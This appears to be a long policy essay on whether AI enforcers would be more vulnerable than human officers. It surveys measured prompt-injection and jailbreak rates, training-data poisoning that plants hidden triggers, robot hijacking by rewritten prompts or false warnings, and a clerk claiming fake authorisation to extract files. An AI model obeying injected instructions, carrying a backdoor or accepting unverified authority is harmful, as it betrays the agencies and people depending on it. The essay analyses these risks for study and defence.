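Most of the other companies' models that Anthropic lists fell between 24 and 53 percent. The ranking is approximate because OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their specific protections against prompt injection.

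Repetition makes a small risk grow. A single attempt on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, each with probability p, would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.004 and k at 15, this gives 5.8 percent. The measured figure is 4.8 percent, probably because attacks almost never work in some scenarios and work easily in others. An agency can therefore protect itself partly by limiting how often one person can try, though such a limit is hard to enforce on an anonymous tip line.

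These were fixed attacks, and an attacker who can adapt does far better. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had trained on the 40 coding scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. The newest version of Shade succeeded in 57 percent of its attempts. Adding probes, which inspect incoming material before the model acts on it, cut this to 13 percent, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much easier for the attacker than real conditions. Attacks succeeded less often outside coding. When the model operated a computer through its screen, an earlier version of Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts. In a web browser with the strongest safeguards on, prepared attacks failed in all 110 scenarios.

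Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in that coding test hit an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's cyber safeguards pass certain requests. Shade failed against all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Government agencies often take years to replace software, so a police force might still be running the equivalent of Opus 4.8 long after its supplier had released a newer model. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test that includes older and smaller models, an average of 19.6 percent of attacks succeeded. The attacks also made the models worse at their ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5 percent of its tasks normally and 62.6 percent under attack, so a suspect might spoil a summary without gaining control of it.

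Defences have nonetheless improved quickly. In February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat. In September, Fable 5.1's rate on a similar task was 0.07 percent per attempt, though the tests may differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. According to OpenAI's internal figures, failures against injected instructions fell from 3.8 percent to 0.2 percent with Astra. No developer has reached zero on every test. *FrontierBreach*, a test by the AI security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

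### Jailbreaks and the people who can use them

A jailbreak comes from the user, and the users of a police or intelligence system are mostly its own staff. Outsiders can attempt one only where the agency lets the public talk to a model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has been able to jailbreak every system it has tested. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests.

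The improvement is uneven. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's red team, which tests models by attacking them, companies have concentrated on a few dangerous subjects, so safeguards against some other kinds of request can be broken in about ten minutes. Breaking the latest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider. In May 2026 the team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hours of expert time may also become a less useful measure, because in February the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

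Companies have meanwhile strengthened the models themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which tested Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. But in four sessions its testers obtained a working attack program by dividing the job into harmless-looking parts and having a weaker model do the rest.

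Most of this effort protects against requests for weapons or hacking tools. A clerk who wants intelligence files above his clearance asks for a summary, which is what the system is for. Training a model to refuse him is difficult because the same request is proper when his supervisor makes it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, is more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. A clerk could try to exploit this tendency by claiming to be taking part in an authorised drill. The better defence is the long-established one of checking the clerk's password and giving the model only the files he is allowed to open, so that it cannot reveal the others whatever he types.

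A model's refusals can also hinder a ruler. Anthropic tests whether its models help users profile dissidents and activists, among other abuses. A ruler who relies on a commercial model might welcome a jailbreak that stopped it from refusing such requests, while one who trained a model domestically could leave the refusals out.

### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Prompt injection has to work when the model reads the text. Data poisoning is done earlier, to the training data, and the attacker may wait years for the result. If the poisoning plants a backdoor, ordinary testing tends to miss it because the testers do not know the word or image that triggers it.

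Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text. Each document contained some ordinary writing, then the trigger, then gibberish.

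With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed when only 100 were used. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but did not need more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training data.

Souly and colleagues then resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Again, the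 number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

The experiments show that planting a backdoor takes little material, but not that 250 web pages could make a finished police system ignore a chosen smuggler. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a model with 13 billion parameters is small compared with the leading ones. A developer may also filter out the planted data, or remove the backdoor through later training without knowing it was there. An attacker would also have to guess years ahead which model the police would buy.

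Fine-tuning is a more promising target. An agency that adapts a model to its own work might use old case files and reports, and Souly and colleagues point out that developers often gather such data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied how hard this is in practice less closely than how hard it is to plant text on the web. Poisoning an archive that the model only consults, as the arms dealer did with one tip, is easier still because the attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to train the model.

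A supplier would have better access than anyone else. Stanley, who works for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a company selling the police both report-writing software and other equipment could train the software to leave the company's equipment out of reports or present it favourably. He bases this argument on what such companies stand to gain.

### Hijacking robots

A language model in a robot turns text into movement. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes RoboPAIR, a method in which one language model repeatedly rewrites its requests until another, which controls a robot, complies. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), researchers used it to get harmful physical actions from a self-driving system, a wheeled robot and a four-legged robot. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that such tests have covered real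 machines as well as simulations. Ordinary jailbreaks don't always work on robots. In an earlier project, BadRobot, they often produced no physical action, because a written plan has no effect unless the machine can carry it out.

RoboPAIR works only if the attacker can communicate with the robot. A bystander may be able to do so without touching any equipment if the robot listens to speech or reads signs, labels or printed codes. Researchers have used visual cues of this kind to mislead models in driving, navigation and drone tasks. A particular visual cue can also trigger a backdoor planted in a robot's software, as in the TrojanRobot attack cited in *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026).

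*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes attacks that use false but plausible warnings to keep a robot stopped or distracted. This could be enough for protesters to get past a line of patrol robots and reach a parliament building, without turning the robots against their operators. Soldiers also stop for a convincing warning, but an officer can ask where it came from, and most would ignore further warnings after the third false alarm in an hour.

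*From bits to atoms* recommends never letting the language model control the motors directly. A separate, simpler program can check each proposed movement and block forbidden ones, such as driving into people. This limits what a hijacker can make the robot do. It helps less against false warnings, because a robot that stops whenever it might be unsafe to move is the easiest kind to immobilise. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) examines a further risk for robots that work as a team, which is that one hijacked machine may pass unsafe actions to the others.

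These demonstrations matter for the more capable robots that would be needed to replace soldiers. Such robots would have to understand spoken orders and unfamiliar surroundings, and those abilities would expose them to manipulation by anyone with a placard or a loudspeaker. The demonstrations have little bearing on a patrol robot that follows a fixed route and only matches faces, because it has no language model to manipulate.

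### Who could attack a closed government system

A secret service can keep its model on an isolated network so that outsiders can't query it, but the model still has to read what outsiders write, because that is why the service uses it. Tips, intercepted messages and the contents of seized phones all come from people who may want to deceive the service.

| Attack | Citizen | Insider | Foreign service |
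|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Possible, but without seeing the result | Possible, and can see what works | Possible, after practice on similar models |
| Jailbreak | Only where the public can use the model | Possible | Needs a recruit or a stolen login |
| Poisoning or backdoor | Can plant text on the web or in tips | Can alter the agency's own data | Can infiltrate a contractor or supplier |
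| Robot hijack | Possible at close range, by sign or voice | Possible through the normal controls | Possible at close range or with inside help |

The main obstacle for a citizen like the dealer is that he does not know which model processes his tip or what instructions it has. Practising on a public model might help, because Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that carried over between several families of models and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But he would still have to guess what filters the agency uses, and outsiders have little way of knowing how good those are. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*, published before an April 2026 deadline for minimum safeguards on high-impact uses, reported that the FBI had not yet completed the required assessments of bias, safety and performance.

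An insider may not need to trick the model. In June 2026, *British police officer accused of using AI to fabricate evidence* (Beschizza, 2026) reported a criminal investigation into an officer in Derbyshire, thought to be the first case of its kind in Britain. If the allegation is true, the officer was at fault and the AI did what it was asked to do. An agency that cuts its staff and gives those who remain more powerful tools will have fewer people who could be bribed, but each of them could do more damage.

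Foreign intelligence services have the money and patience for the harder attacks. They can build a copy of the system, test thousands of variations and plant material long before they need it. But they lack inside information, such as the system's instructions, its filters and a record of what got through. A traitor like Aldrich Ames would still be worth paying if a machine did most of the reading, because he could tell them how to write material that the machine would accept as genuine.

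## Is a weakness shared by every machine worse than scattered human corruption?

A foreign intelligence service that learns what one machine accepts as genuine has usually learned what every copy of that machine accepts, and can then make many of them fail at once. Bribery mostly corrupts officers one at a time, so a smuggler who has bribed the inspector at one crossing still has to bribe the inspector at the next.

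### Why copies fail together

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre makes this argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He points out that different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas copies of a program can easily do so. An autonomous weapon might therefore go wrong less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because the whole fleet could go wrong together.

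Enemies would have strong reasons to cause such a failure, and Scharre lists three ways to do it: hacking the weapons, sending them false data, and exploiting their predictable behavior. He thinks people are harder to manipulate like this. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack his own side will probably take it for a clumsy trick.

The machines Scharre had in mind could do only what their programmers had foreseen. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly calls machines "much more fragile than humans" because they cannot recognise obviously harmful orders. That is less true of today's language models, which can notice when target coordinates match their own base. But copies of one model judge an order in much the same way, so a forged order that fools one will probably fool the rest, whereas a colonel may phone to check an order that fooled another officer.

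Computer scientists call reliance on a single algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a region that plants one variety of crop and can lose all of it to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without a shock of that kind. If every firm adopts the same algorithm, the firms' decisions can get worse overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one firm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers the people whom such algorithms judge. Someone rejected by one employer can normally try another, but if all the employers use the same software, they may all reject the same person. The chance that every decision goes wrong together then matters more than the error rate of each.

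Identical machines can help a ruler at a border, because a smuggler whose trick fails at one gate gains nothing by trying it at another. Suppose a smuggler can approach 50 officers, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least one will take his money is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. If he instead tries a trick on 50 identical gates, and there is a 2 percent chance that it works on that model, his overall chance is still 2 percent. If the trick does work, though, it works at every gate.

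Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that algorithmic monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think, and warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. Their examples include hiring, lending and criminal justice. A border agency has an additional reason to worry, because smugglers search for a flaw that all its machines share.

### A thousand posts

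An invented example shows how much a shared weakness can matter. A state has 1,000 posts and can staff them with officers or with identical machines. Each officer has a 2 percent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. There is also a 2 percent chance that opponents have an exploit, a working method of attack, that disables every machine. Otherwise, all the machines work.

On average, 20 posts fail in either case. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from the average, is very different:

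officers: √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

machines: 1,000 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 140

With officers, the number of failed posts is nearly always between 10 and 30. With machines, it is either zero or 1,000.

If harm were proportional to the number of failed posts, the two forces would be equally good. But neighbouring posts can cover for one that fails, and nobody can cover for all of them. Suppose, then, that harm grows with the square of the number, so that ten failed posts are 100 times as bad as one. Expected harm is the square of the average plus the square of the standard deviation:

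officers: 20² + 4.4² ≈ 420

machines: 20² + 140² = 20,000

The machines now look almost 50 times worse. This comparison flatters the officers, though, because armies sometimes change sides together, as Romania's did in 1989. Add a 2 percent chance that 600 officers defect at once:

officers: 0.98 × 420 + 0.02 × 600² ≈ 7,600

The machines' expected harm is a million times the probability of an exploit, so it is lower than the officers' when that probability is below about 0.76 percent.

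The break-even point depends heavily on how fast harm grows.

| Harm grows | Machines do better if the chance of an exploit is below |
|---|---|
| In proportion to failed posts | 3.2% |
| With the square of failed posts | 0.76% |
| With the cube of failed posts | 0.43% |

Steeper growth favours the officers because the ruler loses 600 posts on their worst day, compared with all 1,000 on the machines' worst day. If 900 officers defected instead of 600, the break-even point in the middle row would rise to about 1.7 percent.

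### Time, timing and partial failure

The example leaves out how long a failure lasts. If opponents find one exploit a year and the state takes 7.3 days to fix each, the machines are out of action 2 percent of the time. Cutting the repair time to less than 2.8 days would bring that below the 0.76 percent threshold. A corrupt inspector, by contrast, may take money for years before anyone catches him.

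A failure can be repaired quickly only if somebody notices it. A thousand dead screens are obvious, but a gate that lets a smuggler through and works normally for everyone else is not. An exploit of that kind could last as long as a corrupt officer's career.

Opponents can also choose when to attack. They may hold an exploit in reserve until the day a crowd marches on the palace, so the machines' record on ordinary days is weak evidence of whether they will obey the ruler on that day. Defection is concentrated in crises too. Armies abandoned the ruler in 21 of the 40 emergencies that Croissant and colleagues counted. If the officers in the example were as likely to defect, their expected harm on the day would be about 189,000, and the machines would do better unless the chance that opponents held an exploit exceeded about 19 percent. The figure of 600 defectors is still invented, and those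 40 emergencies were unusually serious, but a ruler who already expects an uprising can tolerate a much riskier machine than one who doesn't.

Few exploits would disable every machine. Jailbreaks and injected instructions work on some attempts and fail on others. An exploit that reached half the machines would do a quarter of the harm. At a probability of 2 percent, the expected harm would be 5,000, which is less than the officers' 7,600. But the example treats a failed post as merely useless, while an armed robot under an attacker's control can do harm, as can a tank crew that joins the rebels.

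The 2 percent also depends on how hard opponents look for an exploit, and identical machines give them more reason to look. A bribe gains them one post, whereas an exploit might gain them all 1,000, so they will spend far more on finding one.

### Do varied systems fail separately?

The ruler could buy machines from several suppliers. If the 1,000 posts are divided into k equal groups, and each group has an independent 2 percent chance of failing as a whole, expected harm is 400 + 19,600/k.

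| Separate groups | Posts in each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 10,200 |
| 5 | 200 | 4,320 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,360 |
| 100 | 10 | 596 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 420 |

The same formula applies to corruption among officers. If bribery always involved rings of ten colleagues, harm would rise only from 420 to about 600, so small rings matter little compared with a mutiny. Dividing the machines among three unrelated systems would be enough to reduce their expected harm to about 6,900, below that of officers who might defect.

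Unrelated systems are hard to obtain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) checked whether programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems failed the same tests. If two programs each fail ten tests out of 100, chance would give them one failure in common. The real overlap was much larger, even between programs from different models. Nogueira and colleagues then let several programs vote on each answer. Groups of three or five gained only 43 or 44 percent of the reliability they would have gained if their failures had been independent, and groups from a single model gained less than 30 percent. Failures that looked different often had the same cause.

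People share weaknesses too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers who worked separately from the same specification often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes such overlaps to shared training, shared reference materials and ambiguous specifications, but cites later work in which using several versions improved reliability even though they were not independent.

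Those were ordinary errors, but an attacker can search for weaknesses the systems share. Suppose the ruler buys five systems, and half the risk comes from something they all share. There is a 1 percent chance of an exploit that disables all five, and each system has a further 1 percent chance of failing alone. Expected harm is then about 12,000. That is well below the 20,000 for a single system, but nearly three times the 4,320 for five separate ones, and more than the expected harm from the officers.

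The shared part could be an operating system, a camera component or the models' training data. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that sharing training data reliably made different systems' outcomes more alike, while sharing a base model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. All the leading face matchers share a tolerance that morphed passport photos exploit. Such overlap may be growing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which models' errors became more correlated as their capabilities improved, and warns that when the same models write, defend and test software, they tend to miss the same flaws.

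Even when variety prevents a shared weakness, it raises the chance that at least one system is open to attack, from 2 percent with one system to almost 10 percent with five. That helps a smuggler who needs a single open gate, though it hinders a rebel who wants to disable the whole border. More systems also mean more contractors and procedures, and Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that more complex institutions offer more opportunities for subversion.

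If each city's gates are on a separate network, a hacker who takes over one network cannot use it to reach the next city. But isolation does not stop a morphed passport, since the traveller carries the attack from gate to gate. It can also slow repairs, because technicians may have to visit each site to install an update.

Keeping some officers adds variety, because the things that make soldiers mutiny rarely disable software as well. Suppose the ruler gives 250 posts to identical machines, with a 2 percent chance of an exploit, and keeps officers at the other 750, with the same 60 percent of them defecting in a mutiny. Expected harm is about 5,800, compared with 7,600 for officers alone and 20,000 for machines alone. The ruler gains by automating a quarter of the posts even though the chance of an exploit is well above the 0.76 percent threshold. This works only if the exploit and the mutiny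 have separate causes. Officers who see every automated gate fail may conclude that the ruler is finished, and mutiny as a result.

### The race between attack and repair

AI affects the probability of an exploit because both attackers and defenders can use it to search for flaws. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Its designers had hardened it against attack and, unlike in earlier tests, left no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute found that, as recently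 as April, the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network had done so in only three of ten attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that favoured the attacker. The models ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching for them. A setup error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so although they had no passwords, they began much like an intruder who already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The result therefore does not establish that AI could get in from outside or stay hidden from a security team. It is strong evidence, however, that AI can take control of a hardened network from a foothold, which at a police agency might come from a clerk who takes a bribe.

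Most opponents of a government cannot get a leading model with its safeguards off, but they can download an open model. In the AI Security Institute's internal tests in 2025, open models were six to ten months behind leading models in cyber skills. The institute later measured a smaller gap but cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the leading models' most recent advances. Less capable tools are already useful to attackers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, often with cheap open models, so the agencies most at risk are those that neglect routine security.

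Defenders can run the same searches first. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute had several leading models look for configuration errors in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several errors, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre argues that repair is harder to automate than attack (summarised in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker's software gets an immediate signal of whether an attack has worked, while a defender has no signal that clear. The defender is also changing a system that people are using, so a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

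PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, shows how slow repair can be. In early August 2026, researchers working with GPT-5.6 Sol discovered how to take over machines running PHP, which about 70 percent of websites use. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the repair involved about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code, and that details leaked after about ten weeks of secrecy. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempts to use the flaws came four days before the fix, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

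Defenders caused much of the disruption. Website operators, including government agencies, took their services offline on 21 October as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026). In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. A border agency that learned of a flaw in all its gates would similarly have to choose between closing every gate and leaving them all exposed, whereas it can simply replace an inspector it learns is corrupt.

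Whether AI helps the ruler or the attackers may depend mostly on how fast flaws are fixed. In another invented example, attackers need a year on average to find a flaw in the gates' software, while the state's engineers, who can read the code, need three months on average. Each side's chance of finding the flaw stays the same from day to day. Once the engineers find it, they take ten weeks to fix it. The table gives the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed.

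| Speed of search | Time to repair | Chance that attackers find the flaw in time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 weeks | 34% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 10 weeks | 88% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 3 days | 26% |

If attackers and the ruler get equal help in searching for flaws, the attackers thus gain if repair stays slow, and the ruler gains slightly if repair speeds up enough. The National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to install fixes within hours and expose fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Faster fixes do little for a police force that takes a year to install them.

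One fix can repair all 1,000 identical machines, whereas five different systems may need five fixes from five suppliers. Dismissing one corrupt officer does not make the others honest. But a faulty update can also disable every identical machine at once.

### What a ruler who fears overthrow would choose

A customs service can make up for a bad year with several good ones, but a ruler who loses power seldom gets another chance. A ruler may therefore tolerate much daily bribery to avoid a small risk of losing everything. In that case, Scharre's argument seems to favour keeping people, since they are less likely to all fail at once.

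Whether a shared weakness is worse depends on how many failures the ruler can survive. Suppose a ruler falls only if at least 500 of the 1,000 posts fail at once. Officers with a 2 percent chance of a mutiny by 600 are then as dangerous as identical machines with a 2 percent chance of an exploit that disables them all. If a loyal guard lets the ruler survive up to 700 failures, only the exploit is fatal, so officers are the safer choice. If the ruler can survive only 499 failures but divides the machines equally among five separate systems, at least three systems have to fail together, and the chance of that is about one in 13,000. Even if those systems shared a flaw that had a 1 percent chance of disabling them all, they would be about half as dangerous as the officers.

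The ruler's choice also depends on what happens after the posts fail. Mutinous soldiers can march on the palace themselves, whereas disabled cameras only help opponents who are ready to act that day. Rulers whose main rivals are their own generals therefore have reason to accept machines that might fail all at once. Rulers who fear a hostile foreign intelligence service have less reason, especially if the machines are armed and the service could take control of them.

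Scholars can count the mutinies in a long historical record, but the risk from machine enforcers has almost no record because no state has yet relied on machines for most of its coercive force. A cautious ruler may prefer the familiar danger for that reason alone, though one who has survived a mutiny may not.

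## What have states done after their surveillance was deceived or hacked?

Many states already depend on cameras, sensors and listening equipment, and enemies have used some of it against them. The objection's fourth premise is that rulers hold back from automation because they fear manipulation. How these states responded tests that premise more directly than any calculation of what a sensible ruler would do.

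The evidence has two weaknesses. In the main cases, the attackers hacked equipment, destroyed it or misled the people who relied on it, and none of them fooled an AI model with a painted face or a hidden instruction. Much of the reporting on Tehran and Moscow also relies on anonymous sources, some of them in or close to intelligence services, which gain if their enemies stop trusting their own cameras.

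### Tehran: hacked street cameras

Iran has put up tens of thousands of cameras in its capital in response to repeated protests, as Kang and Mednick (2026) report in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*. The state uses some of them to look for women without the compulsory headscarf.

On 28 February 2026, Israel used Tehran's street cameras to help locate Ali Khamenei before the strike that killed him, an intelligence official and another person with knowledge of the operation anonymously told Kang and Mednick of the Associated Press. The second person said Israel had been hacking almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years and copying the footage to servers in Israel. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. Algorithms helped work out where people lived, how they travelled to work and who protected them. Israel had planned the attack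 for months, but brought it forward when it learned that Khamenei and his senior officials would be in the compound that morning.

The cameras were one source among several. Uren's *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (2026) summarises earlier Financial Times reporting that Israel had also penetrated Tehran's mobile phone networks. A cyber operation then disrupted phone service near the compound so that Khamenei's guards could not receive a warning. Israeli officers combined all this with other intelligence, some of it from human sources, according to *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount*, a later Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Amit Assa, a former officer of Israel's domestic security service, told Kang and Mednick that cameras play a key role because they confirm who a person is before commanders decide to strike. Israel might have found Khamenei without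 the cameras, but with less certainty.

How Israel got into the cameras is not public. Security researcher Matt Brown, quoted in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects they were on a private network unreachable from the open internet. Such a network is difficult to get into, but the cameras on it often have no passwords because their designers assumed no intruder would get that far. An intelligence service can prepare by buying the same camera models and searching them for flaws, or tamper with the equipment before delivery. Sanctions made Iran an easier target because they often force it to use older systems and pirated software.

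AI mainly helped the attackers. Israel would have got the same pictures from Tehran's cameras even if Iran had never used AI. Teams of analysts used to need weeks or months to search hacked footage, but the Irish Times describes newer tools that search video from a written description, such as a car that has passed the same spot several times in a short period. Iranian hackers had also got into cameras in Israel, but could make only limited use of them because they had no means of processing so much video.

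Automation can still make a takeover more harmful. Scientific American reports that some cameras send a numerical description of each face along with the video, which lets a computer identify people even in grainy pictures. An intruder could collect those descriptions too, so a network built to find women without head coverings would also help a foreign intelligence service find officials.

Iran's government had years of warning.

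| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | An exile group leaks camera footage of abuses at Tehran's Evin prison |
| June 2022 | Another exile group says it has hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran |
| June 2025 | Israel bombs a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council, which it reportedly located through the cameras |
| September 2025 | A senior member of parliament says that Israel controls all the cameras at the city's intersections |
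| November 2025 | A Tehran city councillor implicitly confirms that footage reached Israel |
| December 2025 | The government installs new cameras to monitor protesters |
| 24 February 2026 | The head of the city council calls US or Israeli access to the cameras unlikely |
| 28 February 2026 | Khamenei dies in the strike |

The evidence for some of these events is stronger than for others. The figure of 5,000 comes from the exile group itself, but Arab News' *Iran exiles claim disrupting Tehran’s surveillance cameras* (2022) reports that an affiliate of Iranian state television acknowledged a disruption. The claim about the June 2025 bombing comes from Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary. The bombing itself endangered Iran's leaders and slightly injured President Masoud Pezeshkian.

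Officials asked for better equipment afterwards. In Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025), the councillor Mehdi Abbasi calls for cameras made in Iran and for security tests on anything connected to the internet. The head of the council, Mehdi Chamran, thought the existing tests were adequate. According to Iran International's *US, Israel access to city cameras ‘unlikely,’ Tehran city council says* (2026), he said four days before the strike that the city checked its cameras before use and knew where the footage went, and that foreigners could see only what television broadcast.

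The new cameras of December 2025 are the strongest evidence against the fourth premise. Although it knew of the danger, the government responded to a wave of protest by extending the camera network, which Israel had apparently used six months earlier to bomb a meeting of the country's leaders. Perhaps some officials, like Chamran, believed that the network was secure. Others may have considered the crowds a more urgent threat than Israel.

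The cameras also exposed the government's enforcers. According to an anonymous official quoted by The Irish Times, Israel hacked the new cameras in real time and used them to identify members of the Basij militia. When the Basij set up checkpoints during the war in March, many members stopped wearing their distinctive camouflage jackets, but Israel could still identify them from traffic and dashboard cameras, car registration numbers and movement patterns recorded by drones. A ruler who keeps human enforcers but leaves hackable cameras around them therefore helps an enemy identify and target them.

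Iran's experience somewhat supports the third premise, that manipulation harms a ruler more than disloyal enforcers do. Khamenei's forces obeyed him, but their obedience did not protect him from an enemy that could see where his guards parked. However, the human sources who helped Israel may have included disloyal officials, so the case does not clearly separate the two kinds of harm.

Uren reports that the government cut off the internet across the country about four hours into the attack. The blackout lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026). Cutting the connection can stop footage from leaving the country, but Iran also does this whenever it fears unrest, so Uren doubts that hacking was the only reason. The blackout does not seem to have ended Israel's surveillance, if Israel could identify checkpoints in March. Iran's cyberspace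 authority said in October that the country now had the technology to deal with cybersecurity threats, according to *Iran 'technically prepared' to counter cybersecurity threats* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV.

None of this amounts to replacing machines with people. The checkpoints put more men on the streets, but Iran was at war, and it had also sent out the Basij in January, when it still trusted its cameras.

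### Moscow and India: sealing or replacing the equipment

A surveillance system in Moscow protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras that watch the city's residents. The Irish Times reports that two anonymous people told the Financial Times that Russia's security services shut down parts of this system after Khamenei's death. One of them said the services turned it back on only after engineers had inspected it and tried to isolate it from the internet. Putin's spokesman did not respond to a request for comment. The report mentions no successful attack on the system, so the shutdown looks like a precaution.

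A speech by Alexander Bortnikov, the director of Russia's security service, the FSB, is better evidence that Russian officials were worried. On 26 May 2026 he addressed a meeting in Irkutsk Region that, according to CIS ATC (2026), brought together security officials from eight former Soviet states. He called the killings in Iran "a clear warning sign" and said that the attackers had located their victims partly through backdoors in Tehran's video surveillance. Kyiv Post's *Russia Warns Smart Cameras Could Expose Leaders’ Locations* notes that he offered no evidence for this. He also warned that dependence on foreign technology leaves a country open to cyberattacks and spying.

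Bortnikov had other reasons to say so. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Through the Themes of AI, Biothreats, and Cyber Operations* (2026) interprets his speeches at the meeting as an attempt to keep influence over Russia's neighbours by presenting them with a common enemy. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in that reading, but The Spectator Australia also suspects some political calculation, at a time when members of the Russian elite are growing dissatisfied. The speech is better evidence of what the FSB wants other governments to believe about foreign cameras than of how Israel got into Tehran's.

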